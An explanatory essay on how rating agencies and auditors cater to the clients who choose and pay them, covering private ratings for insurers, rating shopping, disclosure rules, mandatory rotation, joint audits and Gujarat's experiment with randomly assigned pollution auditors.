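The two studies also disagree about which bonds are affected. The Columbia researchers found the clearest gap among high-yield bonds, while Drexler and Polacek found extra defaults only among safer ones. The studies use different measures, and both include few failures. It seems fairly safe to conclude that private ratings are too high on average, but I would not rely much on any particular estimate of how many notches too high they are.

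### Why it doesn't help to make the user pay

When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same spread instead of the same rating, the extra defaults among privately rated bonds almost disappeared. So the insurers had priced the risk about right and were collecting extra interest for it. But because the capital formula uses ratings, the inflated ratings lowered the capital they had to hold against that risk.

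Insurers' desire for high grades is a problem for the common proposal to have investors pay for ratings, as they did before the 1970s. Drexler and Polacek cite earlier research that found investor-paid ratings more cautious than issuer-paid ones, but those investors wanted help deciding what to buy. An insurer that has already judged a bond for itself needs the rating mainly to satisfy a regulator, so it has no reason to pay for a stricter one.

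Drexler and Polacek say investors pay for private ratings, while KBRA's disclosures list issuers, insurers and underwriters among its paying clients. The evidence therefore does not clearly show who should pay. But the insurer has the same incentive to seek a high grade whoever pays. Paying for an opinion makes users demand accuracy only if they lose when the opinion is wrong. The same applies to an overseer who would like an AI advisor to agree.

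Secrecy makes this worse. An agency that inflates public ratings risks its reputation when the bonds fail, but outsiders can't easily connect a failed bond with a private rating they never saw.

### The regulators' power to challenge a rating

Insurers have little reason to object to a high rating, so the NAIC has gradually given its own staff more ways to object. It first required insurers to prove that a private rating existed, for securities issued from 2018. From 2022 it also asked for the agency's report explaining the rating, though it did not enforce this until 2024. An insurer that can't supply the report may have to treat the bond as if it were rated roughly CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%.

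Since January 1, 2026, regulators have also been able to set aside a rating they don't consider a reasonable assessment of risk. They can compare the bond with similar ones rated by other agencies, check whether its yield fits its rating, and apply their own office's analysis. According to Rosanes, in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, this power covers ratings that differ from the NAIC's own analysis by more than three notches. If so, it would not cover a rating that was too high by 2.74 notches, the average in the withdrawn study.

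Regulators could not use the power for the first months because the NAIC had not finished the necessary software. Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026) announced in *NAIC Report* in August that the process was working, but reported no overturned ratings.

The reporting rules and the coming power to challenge ratings may have indirectly made it harder to inflate ratings. Drexler and Polacek suggest this to explain why the link between an insurer's exposure to the 2021 change and its use of private ratings peaked in 2021 and had vanished by 2025. But insurers' total holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing, so the link may instead have vanished because insurers that the reform had barely affected caught up in their use of private ratings.

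The regulators still depend heavily on the agencies they are supposed to check. After an intruder got into the NAIC's systems in June 2026, KBRA and some other agencies stopped sending it their ratings, and the NAIC had to suspend the designations based on them until August. In 2023 the NAIC decided to assess collateralized loan obligations (CDOs built from company loans) with its own model, but it postponed the plan several times, and its staff have now proposed going back to agency ratings.

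A broader plan would let the NAIC test each agency's ratings and stop accepting them if they were persistently inconsistent. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that insurers, agencies and others submitted about 90 pages of comments. The life insurers' trade group supports having a framework but warned that action against an agency could disrupt insurers and markets. S&P objected that agencies might copy one another's ratings to avoid standing out. That risk is real if the NAIC judges agencies by how far their ratings differ from competitors', but smaller if it judges them by how many of the bonds they rate default. The NAIC's staff are revising the draft.

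## Making the search for an opinion visible

Few regulators have the expertise to overrule a rating. A milder remedy is to let clients choose and pay their evaluators but require them to disclose whom they approached. Sangiorgi and Spatt argue in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (2015) that an issuer can't gain by hiding bad ratings if investors know which ratings it obtained.

### How an investor discounts a single rating

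This is the unraveling process described earlier. Sangiorgi and Spatt also analyze the case where investors know that issuers shop but can't see which ones have.

Suppose 1,000 issuers each need $10 million for a project. A good project returns $20 million and a bad one returns nothing. 40% are good, but not even the issuers know which. Two honest agencies each judge a project correctly 90% of the time. The odds come from Sangiorgi and Spatt's illustration. The average project returns $8 million, less than it costs, so nobody will finance one without a high rating.

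The first agency gives a high rating to 420 projects, of which 360 are good. Half of the 420 issuers then quietly buy a rating from the second agency and publish it only if it is also high.

| Ratings obtained | Ratings published | Projects | Share that are good | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two high | Two high | 165 | 98% | $19.6 million |
| One high | One high | 210 | 86% | $17.1 million |
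| One high, one low | One high | 45 | 40% | $8.0 million |

An investor who sees one high rating can't tell the second row from the third. Of the 255 projects in those two rows, 45 (about 18%) have a hidden low rating. The investor will therefore pay

E(H) − q × [E(H) − E(H,L)]

where E(H) is the worth of a project with one high rating and no other, E(H,L) is its worth with one high and one low, and q is the chance that a low rating is hidden. With these numbers, the price is $15.5 million.

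Investors break even on average at that price, but the shopping still does harm. The 210 issuers that didn't shop each receive $1.6 million less than their projects are worth, while the 45 with something to hide each receive $7.5 million too much. Those 45 also spend $10 million each on projects worth $8 million.

If investors could see that these 45 issuers had bought a second rating, they would assume it was low and refuse to finance the projects. Issuers would also have less reason to shop. If investors took a single high rating at face value, an issuer that already had one would gain nearly $2 million on average from a second rating it could hide, but only about $0.4 million from one that investors knew about.

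Agencies can charge more for a rating that is worth more to the issuer. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, they therefore keep their contacts with issuers secret when they have the choice, so they are unlikely to disclose them voluntarily.

Investors in ordinary corporate bonds seem to apply some discount even without being told which issuers shopped. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that bonds with upwardly biased ratings were more likely to default and that buyers demanded higher yields on them. But issuers often delayed less favorable ratings until after the sale, so a disclosure rule would have to cover ratings still in progress when the bond is sold.

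### Why informal soundings have to count

Disclosure works in the model because investors see every contact. Sangiorgi and Spatt acknowledge that in practice the parties have some discretion over what counts as a rating and what is only a preliminary assessment. A banker might describe a deal to an analyst over the phone and ask roughly how much of it could be rated AAA. If the answer is discouraging and the banker never orders a rating, there may be nothing to report.

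An incomplete record could be worse than none. Suppose the issuers in the example phone the second agency to ask what rating it would give, and order a formal rating only if the answer is favorable. The official record would show that all 255 issuers with one published rating had sought only one. Investors who trusted the record would stop applying the discount and pay $17.1 million for projects worth $15.5 million on average.

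It is also unclear what issuers should have to disclose, since a rejected grade may apply to a version of the product that they never sold. Listing the agencies they approached avoids this problem. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, such a list may work as well as publishing the grades, because investors can infer that a missing rating was low. Real investors would be less certain, since an issuer might also drop an agency for being slow or expensive.

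### What companies reveal when they change auditors

US companies have to disclose more about a change of auditor than issuers do about the rating agencies they turned down. They report the change on Form 8-K, and Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what the filing must include. When Lennox studied these filings, companies had to report any disagreements with the old auditor, any modified opinions from the previous two years, and whether the audit committee had recommended or approved the change. A professional body also required the departing auditor to notify the SEC, which could then identify companies that had failed to file.

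Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell significantly when companies reported a disagreement with their auditor. Investors may have been reacting to the accounting problem rather than to possible opinion shopping. Either way, managers who own shares have a reason not to dismiss an auditor during a dispute, and to settle the dispute before it becomes a disagreement they must report.

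The filings haven't stopped opinion shopping. Britain did not require companies to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change of auditor, so Lennox expected the stricter American rules to make shopping less attractive. He still found evidence of it in both countries, though his results don't show how much shopping the filings prevented.

The rules also leave part of the search undisclosed. A company must disclose certain earlier consultations with the auditor it hires, but not those with firms it consulted and rejected. A company that approached four firms, as Broadview did, would name only the one it chose. The requirements may change, because the SEC asked for comments in January 2026 on reforming all of Regulation S-K, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

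### Charging for the preliminary review

In June 2008, the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers for preliminary reviews. This made shopping more expensive, because an issuer had to pay for each additional opinion even if it disliked the result. It also meant that an agency would earn something for giving bad news. The fees did not show investors which issuers had shopped.

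Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that such fees reduce the incentive to shop but don't eliminate it. In the example above, a $500,000 fee would not deter an issuer that expected to gain nearly $2 million from a second rating it could hide.

The agreement also banned fees that depended on the rating, but agencies could still charge a second fee when the issuer published it. Since issuers tend to publish the ratings they like, an agency could earn more by giving a high one.

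### Whether issuers must disclose shadow ratings

In fall 2009, the SEC proposed a rule requiring disclosure of shadow ratings, but never adopted it. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, officials and legislators discussed the idea during the debate on financial reform, but the Dodd-Frank Act did not require it. The SEC then had many other rules to write under the Act, and the proposal lost priority.

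Under rules that took effect in June 2015, agencies must publish a form with each rating. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), the form identifies the version of the method used, describes the data, and explains how sensitive the rating is to the agency's assumptions. The rules cover preliminary ratings only if the agency expects to make them public. Investors therefore learn a good deal about the published rating, but not whether the issuer rejected a lower one.

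The European Union did make part of this disclosure mandatory. Its 2009 regulation requires rating agencies to disclose which structured products they received for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer did not hire them. The disclosure shows which agencies an issuer approached, but not what ratings they proposed. Investors don't seem to have been fully reassured, because the study of European securities described earlier still found signs of shopping in prices after further reforms in 2013.

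### Giving the data to agencies that were not hired

The SEC did adopt another proposal in 2009, an amendment to Rule 17g-5 that lets rival agencies check ratings of structured-finance products. Since June 2010, an agency hired to rate one has had to list it on a password-protected website, along with the issuer's name and the date the rating process began. Whenever the arranger gives the hired agency information, it must post all of that information at the same time on a site that other registered agencies can use.

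Those agencies can then publish an unsolicited rating, one that the issuer did not request. An agency that looks up ten or more securities in a year must rate at least 10% of them. The SEC hoped that the possibility of a lower rating from a competitor would make it harder for issuers to pressure the agency they had hired. But investors can't use the websites, so they still can't check which agencies an issuer approached.

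The idea has some theoretical support. Fulghieri and two coauthors (2013) built a model in which an agency improves its reputation by publishing unfavorable unsolicited ratings, because they show investors that it resists inflating ratings. Under certain conditions, this leads to stricter standards. In the model, unsolicited ratings are lower than solicited ones only because issuers pay for all the favorable ones.

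Unhired agencies have hardly used the data. In 2018, two industry groups told the SEC that very few had asked for access, and the SEC directed its staff to evaluate the rule's effectiveness further. In their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025), CREFC, MBA and SIFMA said they knew of no unsolicited rating issued under the rule since 2010, and of no investor who had asked an outside agency for one.

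These groups represent firms that have to post the data, and they want the SEC to drop the requirement. But the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, which justified keeping the rule in 2024, mentioned only the potential for unsolicited ratings and gave no examples. Some agencies have published unsolicited commentary on competitors' ratings, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*, but it isn't clear whether they used the posted data.

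The agencies have reason to be reluctant, since an unhired agency would have to analyze a complicated deal without pay and might offend a banker whose next deal it hoped to rate.

The SEC's staff estimated that the rule would cost about $14.1 million a year, mostly for updating existing deals. They expected about 1,480 new deals a year and 9,250 existing ones that needed updates.

CREFC, MBA and SIFMA also object to the requirement that arrangers post what they tell an agency orally. Arrangers often can't record these conversations, so they write to the analysts instead, which the groups say slows the exchange of information. But underwriters used such conversations to talk analysts out of their objections to CDOs, so a written record may be an advantage.

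Some early opinions seem to fall outside the rule. In September 2010, S&P limited its confidential ratings to the issuer's internal use, which effectively exempted them from the rule, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P Restricts Confidential Ratings to 'Internal Use'* (2010). An issuer could use a confidential rating to learn S&P's opinion before deciding whether to ask for a public one.

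### Why disclosure can't cure catering

Sangiorgi and Spatt assume that agencies always report what they find. Suppose instead that the first agency in the example is so afraid of losing clients that it gives all 1,000 projects a high rating. Each issuer obtains one rating and publishes it. The record of contacts is complete, but investors can't use the rating to tell which projects are good. Those who trust it will pay $17.1 million for projects worth $8 million on average.

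A list of the agencies an issuer contacted would have revealed little about most CDOs before the crisis, because it would have shown two agencies that both published the same rating.

Disclosure might reduce catering indirectly. If investors could see that an issuer had dropped an agency, the issuer would have more to lose by carrying out a threat to leave. But if the agency gives in first, there is no departure to disclose. Agencies can have good reason to give in. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 news report that Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

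Disclosure also helps only if its recipients want an accurate opinion. A life insurer that can hold less capital because of a generous private rating has little use for a list of the agencies that refused to give one. Its regulator and policyholders would have more reason to read it.

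## Mandatory rotation and joint audits

Since disclosure can't prevent catering, regulators have tried two other ways to reduce the pressure on auditors while letting the company choose and pay them. One is to set a maximum or minimum period for which a company may or must keep the same auditor. The other is to require a company to hire two audit firms that sign one report.

### What a fixed term does to the threat of dismissal

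Under mandatory rotation, a company must change audit firms after a maximum number of years. In the earlier example of low-balling, an auditor earned $15,000 a year above its costs from an established client. With a six-year limit, it has $75,000 of future profit to lose at the end of its first year, $15,000 at the end of its fifth and nothing in its sixth. The client's threat to leave therefore gets weaker as the limit approaches. The auditor also knows that a successor will soon review its work, so it has a reason to correct doubtful items before it leaves.

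The limit gives much less protection at the start, when most of the auditor's profit lies ahead and the client can still dismiss it. Mandatory retention covers those years by setting a minimum term. A company that has to keep its auditor for three years can't immediately dismiss it for a warning in the first. The company can still refuse to reappoint the auditor afterward, which could bring the pressure back in the third year. However, earlier research cited by Lee and colleagues (2024) in *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* found that auditors in Belgium, which has three-year terms, gave more modified opinions in the last year of the term, perhaps because they knew their clients better by then.

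Rotation has a drawback, because a new auditor doesn't know which of the managers' estimates have been wrong before and has to rely more on their explanations. Findings from Italy, where companies must change auditors after nine years, differ on how much this matters. Lee and colleagues describe one study in which the new auditors worked longer hours for lower fees and still allowed larger adjustments to profits. In another study, with a larger sample, rotation was associated with smaller adjustments after the researchers controlled for fees.

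Mandatory rotation can also hide opinion shopping. By Lennox's figures, about 43 of every 1,000 American companies dismissed their auditor in a given year. A ten-year limit on auditor tenure would force up to 100 of every 1,000 to change each year. A company could wait for its forced change and then pick a lenient successor, and investors would see only that it had obeyed the law.

Rotation also forces many companies to look for a new auditor at the same time. When Korea introduced a six-year limit, the audit firm Samjung-KPMG built a showroom to demonstrate its procedures, and its rival Anjin-Deloitte said it had sent proposals to every company that had to change auditors, according to *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025). A company might use this competition to find a better auditor, or to find one that hints it will be flexible.

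### The limits in Europe and the American rejection

In 2014, the European Union adopted a ten-year limit for the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states may set a shorter limit or allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids after the first ten, or 24 if it then uses joint auditors. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years, and under guidance from CEAOB, the committee of European audit supervisors, a shorter break doesn't restart the count. The partners who lead the audit must leave it after seven years even if their firm stays.

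The outgoing firm must give its successor access to its detailed reports from earlier years, so that less knowledge is lost. For a new appointment, the audit committee must propose at least two candidates and justify its preference, and the company can't exclude firms with a small market share. This makes it harder for managers to get a favorite appointed, but the company still chooses its auditor. The minimum engagement is one year unless a member state requires more. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion in the third year may therefore be able to replace the auditor at the next renewal instead of waiting until the tenth year.

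For credit ratings, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) requires rotation only for re-securitizations, such as CDOs that held tranches of other deals. An agency may rate new re-securitizations backed by the same originator's assets for four years. It must then stop for as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, though it may keep monitoring the deals it has already rated. The EU chose this market partly because re-securitizations had performed badly in the crisis. It also reasoned that their risk is mostly specific to each deal, so switching agencies loses little accumulated knowledge. Much more would be lost by replacing an agency that has followed a manufacturer's bonds for 20 years.

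The rule exempts small agencies so that newcomers can keep the clients they win. It also doesn't apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of an originator's outstanding re-securitizations. The EU reasons that four agencies already provide a variety of views. But an originator with four agencies can drop any one of them and still have the others, so the exemption removes the limit where a threat to leave may be most believable.

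The same regulation requires at least two ratings, from agencies with separate owners, for any structured product whose issuer wants a rating. The issuer must also consider hiring an agency with no more than 10% of the market, and record the fact if it doesn't hire one. Requiring a second rating reduces the gain from shopping but doesn't remove it. If an issuer obtains three honest ratings and publishes the best two, their average is 0.42 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.85 if it published only the best one. The requirement does little to prevent catering, since most CDOs sold before the crisis already had two ratings.

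The United States considered mandatory auditor rotation but dropped the idea. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audit firms, raised it in August 2011 and received 684 comment letters. CFO magazine could not find one that wholeheartedly supported it. In July 2013, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation (Journal of Accountancy, 2013). The bill's supporters argued that audit committees, not regulators, should decide when to change auditors (Congressional Record, 2013). The bill also needed the Senate's approval. In February 2014, the PCAOB's chairman said the board was no longer working on rotation.

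According to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*, the opposition to mandatory rotation came from companies, audit committees and accounting firms. They know the costs of rotation well, but the rule would also have restricted them, so their letters are weak evidence about whether rotation protects investors.

### Opinion shopping under Korea's minimum and maximum terms

Korea introduced its rules in steps, so researchers can compare the periods. Companies on its main exchange had to keep an auditor for three years from 1997, and those on KOSDAQ, an exchange for smaller growing companies, from 2002. From 2006, all listed companies also had to change auditors after six years, including years the auditor had already served. Regulators soon complained about the cost, and in 2009 the legislature voted to abolish the six-year limit.

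Lee and colleagues studied 12,867 company-years from 2000 to 2009. Korean auditors seldom qualify an opinion, but they often add a paragraph about a problem such as doubt about the company's survival or dealings with related companies. The researchers therefore counted an opinion as modified if it contained such a paragraph, and about 55% did. Among companies with a modified opinion the year before, 23.3% of those that changed auditors got a clean one, compared with 13.7% of those that kept their auditor.

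Using Lennox's method, the researchers estimated that the minimum term reduced the probability of shopping by about 14 percentage points. Adding the maximum term raised it by about the same amount, so companies shopped about as often under both rules as under neither.

These figures are less precise than they look. The six-year limit applied to every listed company from 2006, so other changes around that time could have caused the rise. When the researchers allowed for differences between years, the effect of rotation was only marginally significant. They also observed rotation only in combination with a minimum term.

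A bigger problem is that the measure counts a company as having shopped if the law forces it to change auditors and the model predicts that the new one will be more lenient. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 4,341 cases in which companies were free to keep or change their auditor. The estimated effect of the minimum term fell by more than half, and neither rule had a statistically clear effect once they allowed for differences between years. I think the results are a reason to doubt that rotation reduces shopping, but they do not prove that rotation increases it.

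*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* uses data on companies that were free to keep or change their auditor to estimate which option companies bound by law would have preferred. In 4,210 of 7,456 company-years, the law required what the company probably wanted anyway. The study calls this disguised opinion shopping, although the author accepts that some of the matches may be coincidences.

| What the law required | Company-years | Share in which the company probably wanted the same | Modified opinions, compared with companies that wanted the opposite |
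|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the auditor | 6,962 | 57.9% | Odds about 19% lower |
| Change the auditor | 494 | 36.4% | No clear difference |

Companies that had to keep an auditor they probably wanted to keep also made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can influence, and their accounts contained more irregular digit patterns, a possible sign of manipulation. No such differences appeared among companies that had to change auditors, but with only 494 of those cases, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

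Once these companies were free to choose again, those that had been content to stay had about 46% lower odds of switching auditors than those that had probably wanted to leave. If 30% of the companies that wanted to leave switched, about 19% of the content ones would. The author interprets this as a reward for auditors that had been accommodating. It may be, but the study classed companies as content because its model predicted they would prefer to stay, so we would expect fewer of them to leave anyway.

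The 2024 and 2025 studies can both be right, even though the first seems to support minimum terms and the second seems to count against them. A rule that stops a company from dismissing a strict auditor also keeps a lenient one in place. Korean companies could choose their auditor freely in the first year of each three-year term, so they had a strong reason to choose carefully. Until 2011, their auditors had no formal right to resign over improper pressure. Korea later tried a stronger remedy, in which the regulator designates the auditor for some companies.

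### How two firms produce one report

France has required listed companies to have at least two auditors since 1966. The two firms plan the audit together and divide the work, for example by line of business or by country. Each reviews the other's work, and both sign a single report for which they are jointly liable. Lobo, Paugam and colleagues (2013) stress in *Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism* that this is not a double audit, because neither firm does all the work.

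In a joint audit, usually only one firm examines a given account in detail, which limits what a second firm can add. If two firms independently examined everything and each had a 60% chance of finding a particular error, at least one would find it 84% of the time. When they divide the work, the gain depends on how carefully each firm reviews the accounts the other examined.

Joint audits may do more for the auditors' independence. The two firms share the fee, so each has less to lose if the client leaves, and managers have to persuade both to get a clean report. The company can also appoint the firms in different years, so that one already knows the business when the other is new. This prevents much of the loss of knowledge that occurs in ordinary rotation, which may be why the EU allows a longer maximum term for joint auditors.

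In a joint audit, however, each firm can save money by leaving work to the other. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modeled this free-riding in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* They assumed that a large audit firm can gather evidence more cheaply than a small one, and that it bears more of the losses from lawsuits and damaged reputation if the accounts turn out to be wrong. In their model, two large firms together gather evidence as precise as one large firm would alone, and charge less. A large and a small firm together gather less precise evidence than the large firm would alone.

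The result is at odds with the European Commission's earlier proposal to pair large firms with small ones, which was meant to give the small firms more business. But the model assumes that the two firms can coordinate at no fixed cost. If they can't, even two large firms may charge more than one would. The model also concerns how much the auditors find out, and a pair that finds out less may still be more willing to report what it finds.

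An earlier version of the paper raised another concern, which Lobo and colleagues call "internal opinion shopping". A company that wants to book a doubtful profit can ask both firms, then use the more favorable answer to press the other firm. The stricter firm can still refuse to sign, but its partners know that the company will decide whether to reappoint them and already employs a more agreeable firm. The two firms may also compete to please the company in the hope of selling it other services.

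### Evidence from France and Denmark

Lobo and colleagues compared different pairs of auditors at France's largest listed companies, excluding financial firms, from 2006 to 2009. They focused on goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. A company should write goodwill down when the acquisition disappoints, but the amount depends heavily on managers' forecasts. When performance was poor, companies with one Big 4 auditor and one smaller auditor were more likely to write down goodwill than companies with two Big 4 auditors, and they disclosed more about it.

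This suggests free-riding didn't undermine the mixed pairs' audits. Lobo and colleagues think the Big 4 firm in such a pair was stricter because it would bear most of the blame for a failure. But companies choose their own pairs, and cautious accounts are not always accurate. An earlier French study found that companies with two Big 4 auditors made smaller adjustments in favor of higher profits, which suggests instead that pairs of Big 4 firms are stricter.

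A joint audit can lose its purpose when one of the auditors does little of the work. A note adopted in Denmark in 1995 recommended that both auditors take part in every phase, but it set no minimum share of the work. Some companies ended up with what Danes called a "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by the French audit regulator H2A, describes this practice and adds that it was apparently not widespread.

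When Denmark made the second auditor optional, only 24% of listed companies kept two, according to research cited by Lobo and colleagues. H2A puts the share at 32% in 2005, but it had fallen to 2% by 2019. Companies clearly didn't think a second auditor was worth paying for, but this is weaker evidence about its value to investors, since a company that wanted an easy audit would also drop the second auditor.

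Studies of audit quality before and after the change are more useful. *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality in the Context of the European Blue Chips* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021) describes two, and neither found that the quality of Danish audits depended on having two auditors. Danish finance chiefs didn't see a difference either. But if the second auditor had often done little, dropping it would have had little effect on quality. The result may not apply to France, where auditors have had to divide the work evenly since 2007 and inspectors check that they do.

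Garcia-Blandon and colleagues compared large French companies with similar companies in 15 other European countries, using 2,013 company-years from 2009 to 2016. The French companies made discretionary adjustments of about the same size, but may have been more likely to narrowly beat an earnings target, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach it. Other researchers who compared European companies reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that French companies paid higher audit fees but had lower audit risk, and attributed the higher fees to extra work.

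These comparisons can't separate the effect of a second auditor from the effects of other differences between France and its neighbors, such as in law or ownership, because every large French company has joint auditors. In Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary, researchers found better audits at companies that chose them, but those companies may have had better accounts to begin with.

### When the remedies are worth their cost

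Rotation is most worthwhile when a new auditor or rating agency has little to learn and the current one depends heavily on one client's future fees. Ratings of re-securitizations meet these conditions better than audits of complicated companies do. Changing the lead partner costs less than changing the firm, and one study of Italian companies found that rotating the firm added no measurable benefit over rotating the partner. The audit firm should choose the new partner without the client's help, since companies in China successfully shopped for opinions by changing partners.

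A minimum term is more useful against a company that punishes strict auditors. An auditor under improper pressure should still be able to resign and tell the regulator why. The audit committee should also control reappointment, or managers could replace a strict auditor when the term ends.

A regulator can test whether rotation is working by looking at which auditors companies choose when they have to change. If companies with bad opinions move to auditors that seldom give them, and then receive clean opinions although their finances haven't improved, they are probably using the rule to hide opinion shopping. If accounts audited by a new auditor in its first year need more corrections later, the more likely problem is that new auditors know too little about their clients. Under a minimum term, it is worrying if companies reappoint auditors that accepted doubtful profits and replace those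 that gave warnings.

A joint audit is easier to justify at a large company whose operations one firm would struggle to cover, or whose fee one firm could hardly afford to lose. It is worth paying for only if somebody checks that both firms do real work. An audit committee can ask for each firm's hours and the notes from its review of the other's work. If one firm has done nearly everything, or the review notes contain no questions, the company effectively has only one auditor. The committee should also record each firm's objections, because a company can still shop for opinions by regularly replacing the firm that objected.

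## Taking the choice of rater or auditor away from the client

Rotation and joint audits still let the company pick its auditors, but under assignment a regulator or another third party picks them, sometimes by lottery. The client can then no longer shop, and an audit firm can't win business through a reputation for leniency. The best test of this remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

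### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the scheme already had. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify an audit firm that filed false reports.

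Nobody involved trusted the reports. Auditors and factories said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300, and factories that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

### What the experiment changed

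The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
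- Engineering colleges made back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots in the plant. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

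Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of the ordinary plants. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### The same auditors gave different answers

The auditors reported that about 85% of readings at the ordinary plants were within the legal limits, but only about 56% of the back-check readings were. So 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

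The invented numbers clustered just below the limit. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke this limit, while the back-checks showed that 59% did.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%, but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of their particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks at the same plants.

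Duflo and colleagues could test whether more honest firms had simply signed up for the new system, because some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Comparing their readings with the back-checks showed a difference in the same direction, though with fewer data it could have been due to chance. Better auditors therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The firms had been catering to their clients, and they largely stopped where the client had no power over them and somebody checked their work.

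The plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. With the highest 1% of readings capped, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

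### Why the result belongs to the whole package

Every plant under the new system got all of its parts, so the experiment can't show what random assignment alone would have achieved. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they also thought that some parts would fail without the others. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the sampling. One who was paid well but not back-checked could skip it and keep the fee, or take a bribe from the plant as well. Back-checks without assignment would leave plants free to seek out lenient firms.

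When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend at the other plants. This is some evidence that the bonus affected reporting, but the researchers did not randomize when it started, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

The bonus was also flawed because it ranked auditors against one another. If all of them had become equally careless, half would still have earned the top rate. Two years may not have been long enough for this problem to appear. A fixed standard of accuracy would avoid it.

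### How much checking is enough

Suppose an auditor fakes five readings and the regulator checks each with a probability of 20%. All five escape with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance of escape drops quickly as an auditor fakes more:

| Share of readings checked | 1 false reading escapes | All 5 escape | All 10 escape | All 20 escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
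| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants, visiting each three times a year and measuring eight pollutants per visit, which makes 360 readings a year. If 29% were false, back-checks at the 20% rate would cover about 21 of the false ones. So a modest rate of checking exposes an auditor who fakes readings routinely, but often misses one who does it only as a favor to a single client.

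The figures in the table are for a regulator that separately picks each reading to recheck. Sending someone to a plant to repeat all the readings from one visit is cheaper, but then the regulator catches either all the false readings from that visit or none of them. If all five false readings came from the same visit and the regulator rechecked a fifth of visits, it would miss all five 80% of the time.

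A single mismatch is also weak evidence against an auditor, because pollution varies from day to day and half of the back-checks took place more than ten days after the audit. The researchers therefore judged auditors by the average gap between audit and back-check across many readings. Averaging should roughly cancel out an honest auditor's errors, but not errors that consistently favor the client.

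A regulator can check less often if it imposes larger penalties. If an auditor earns $100 for a false reading and faces a 20% chance of a check, the penalty has to exceed $500 to make faking unprofitable. At a 5% chance, it has to exceed $2,000. Larger penalties deter faking only if auditors believe the regulator will impose them.

### What Gujarat kept when it extended the reform

The Pollution Control Board's leaders approved the new design for the whole state in 2012, but did not get the High Court's permission until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a network that includes the researchers who ran the experiment. The plants again pay for the audits, at a fixed price.

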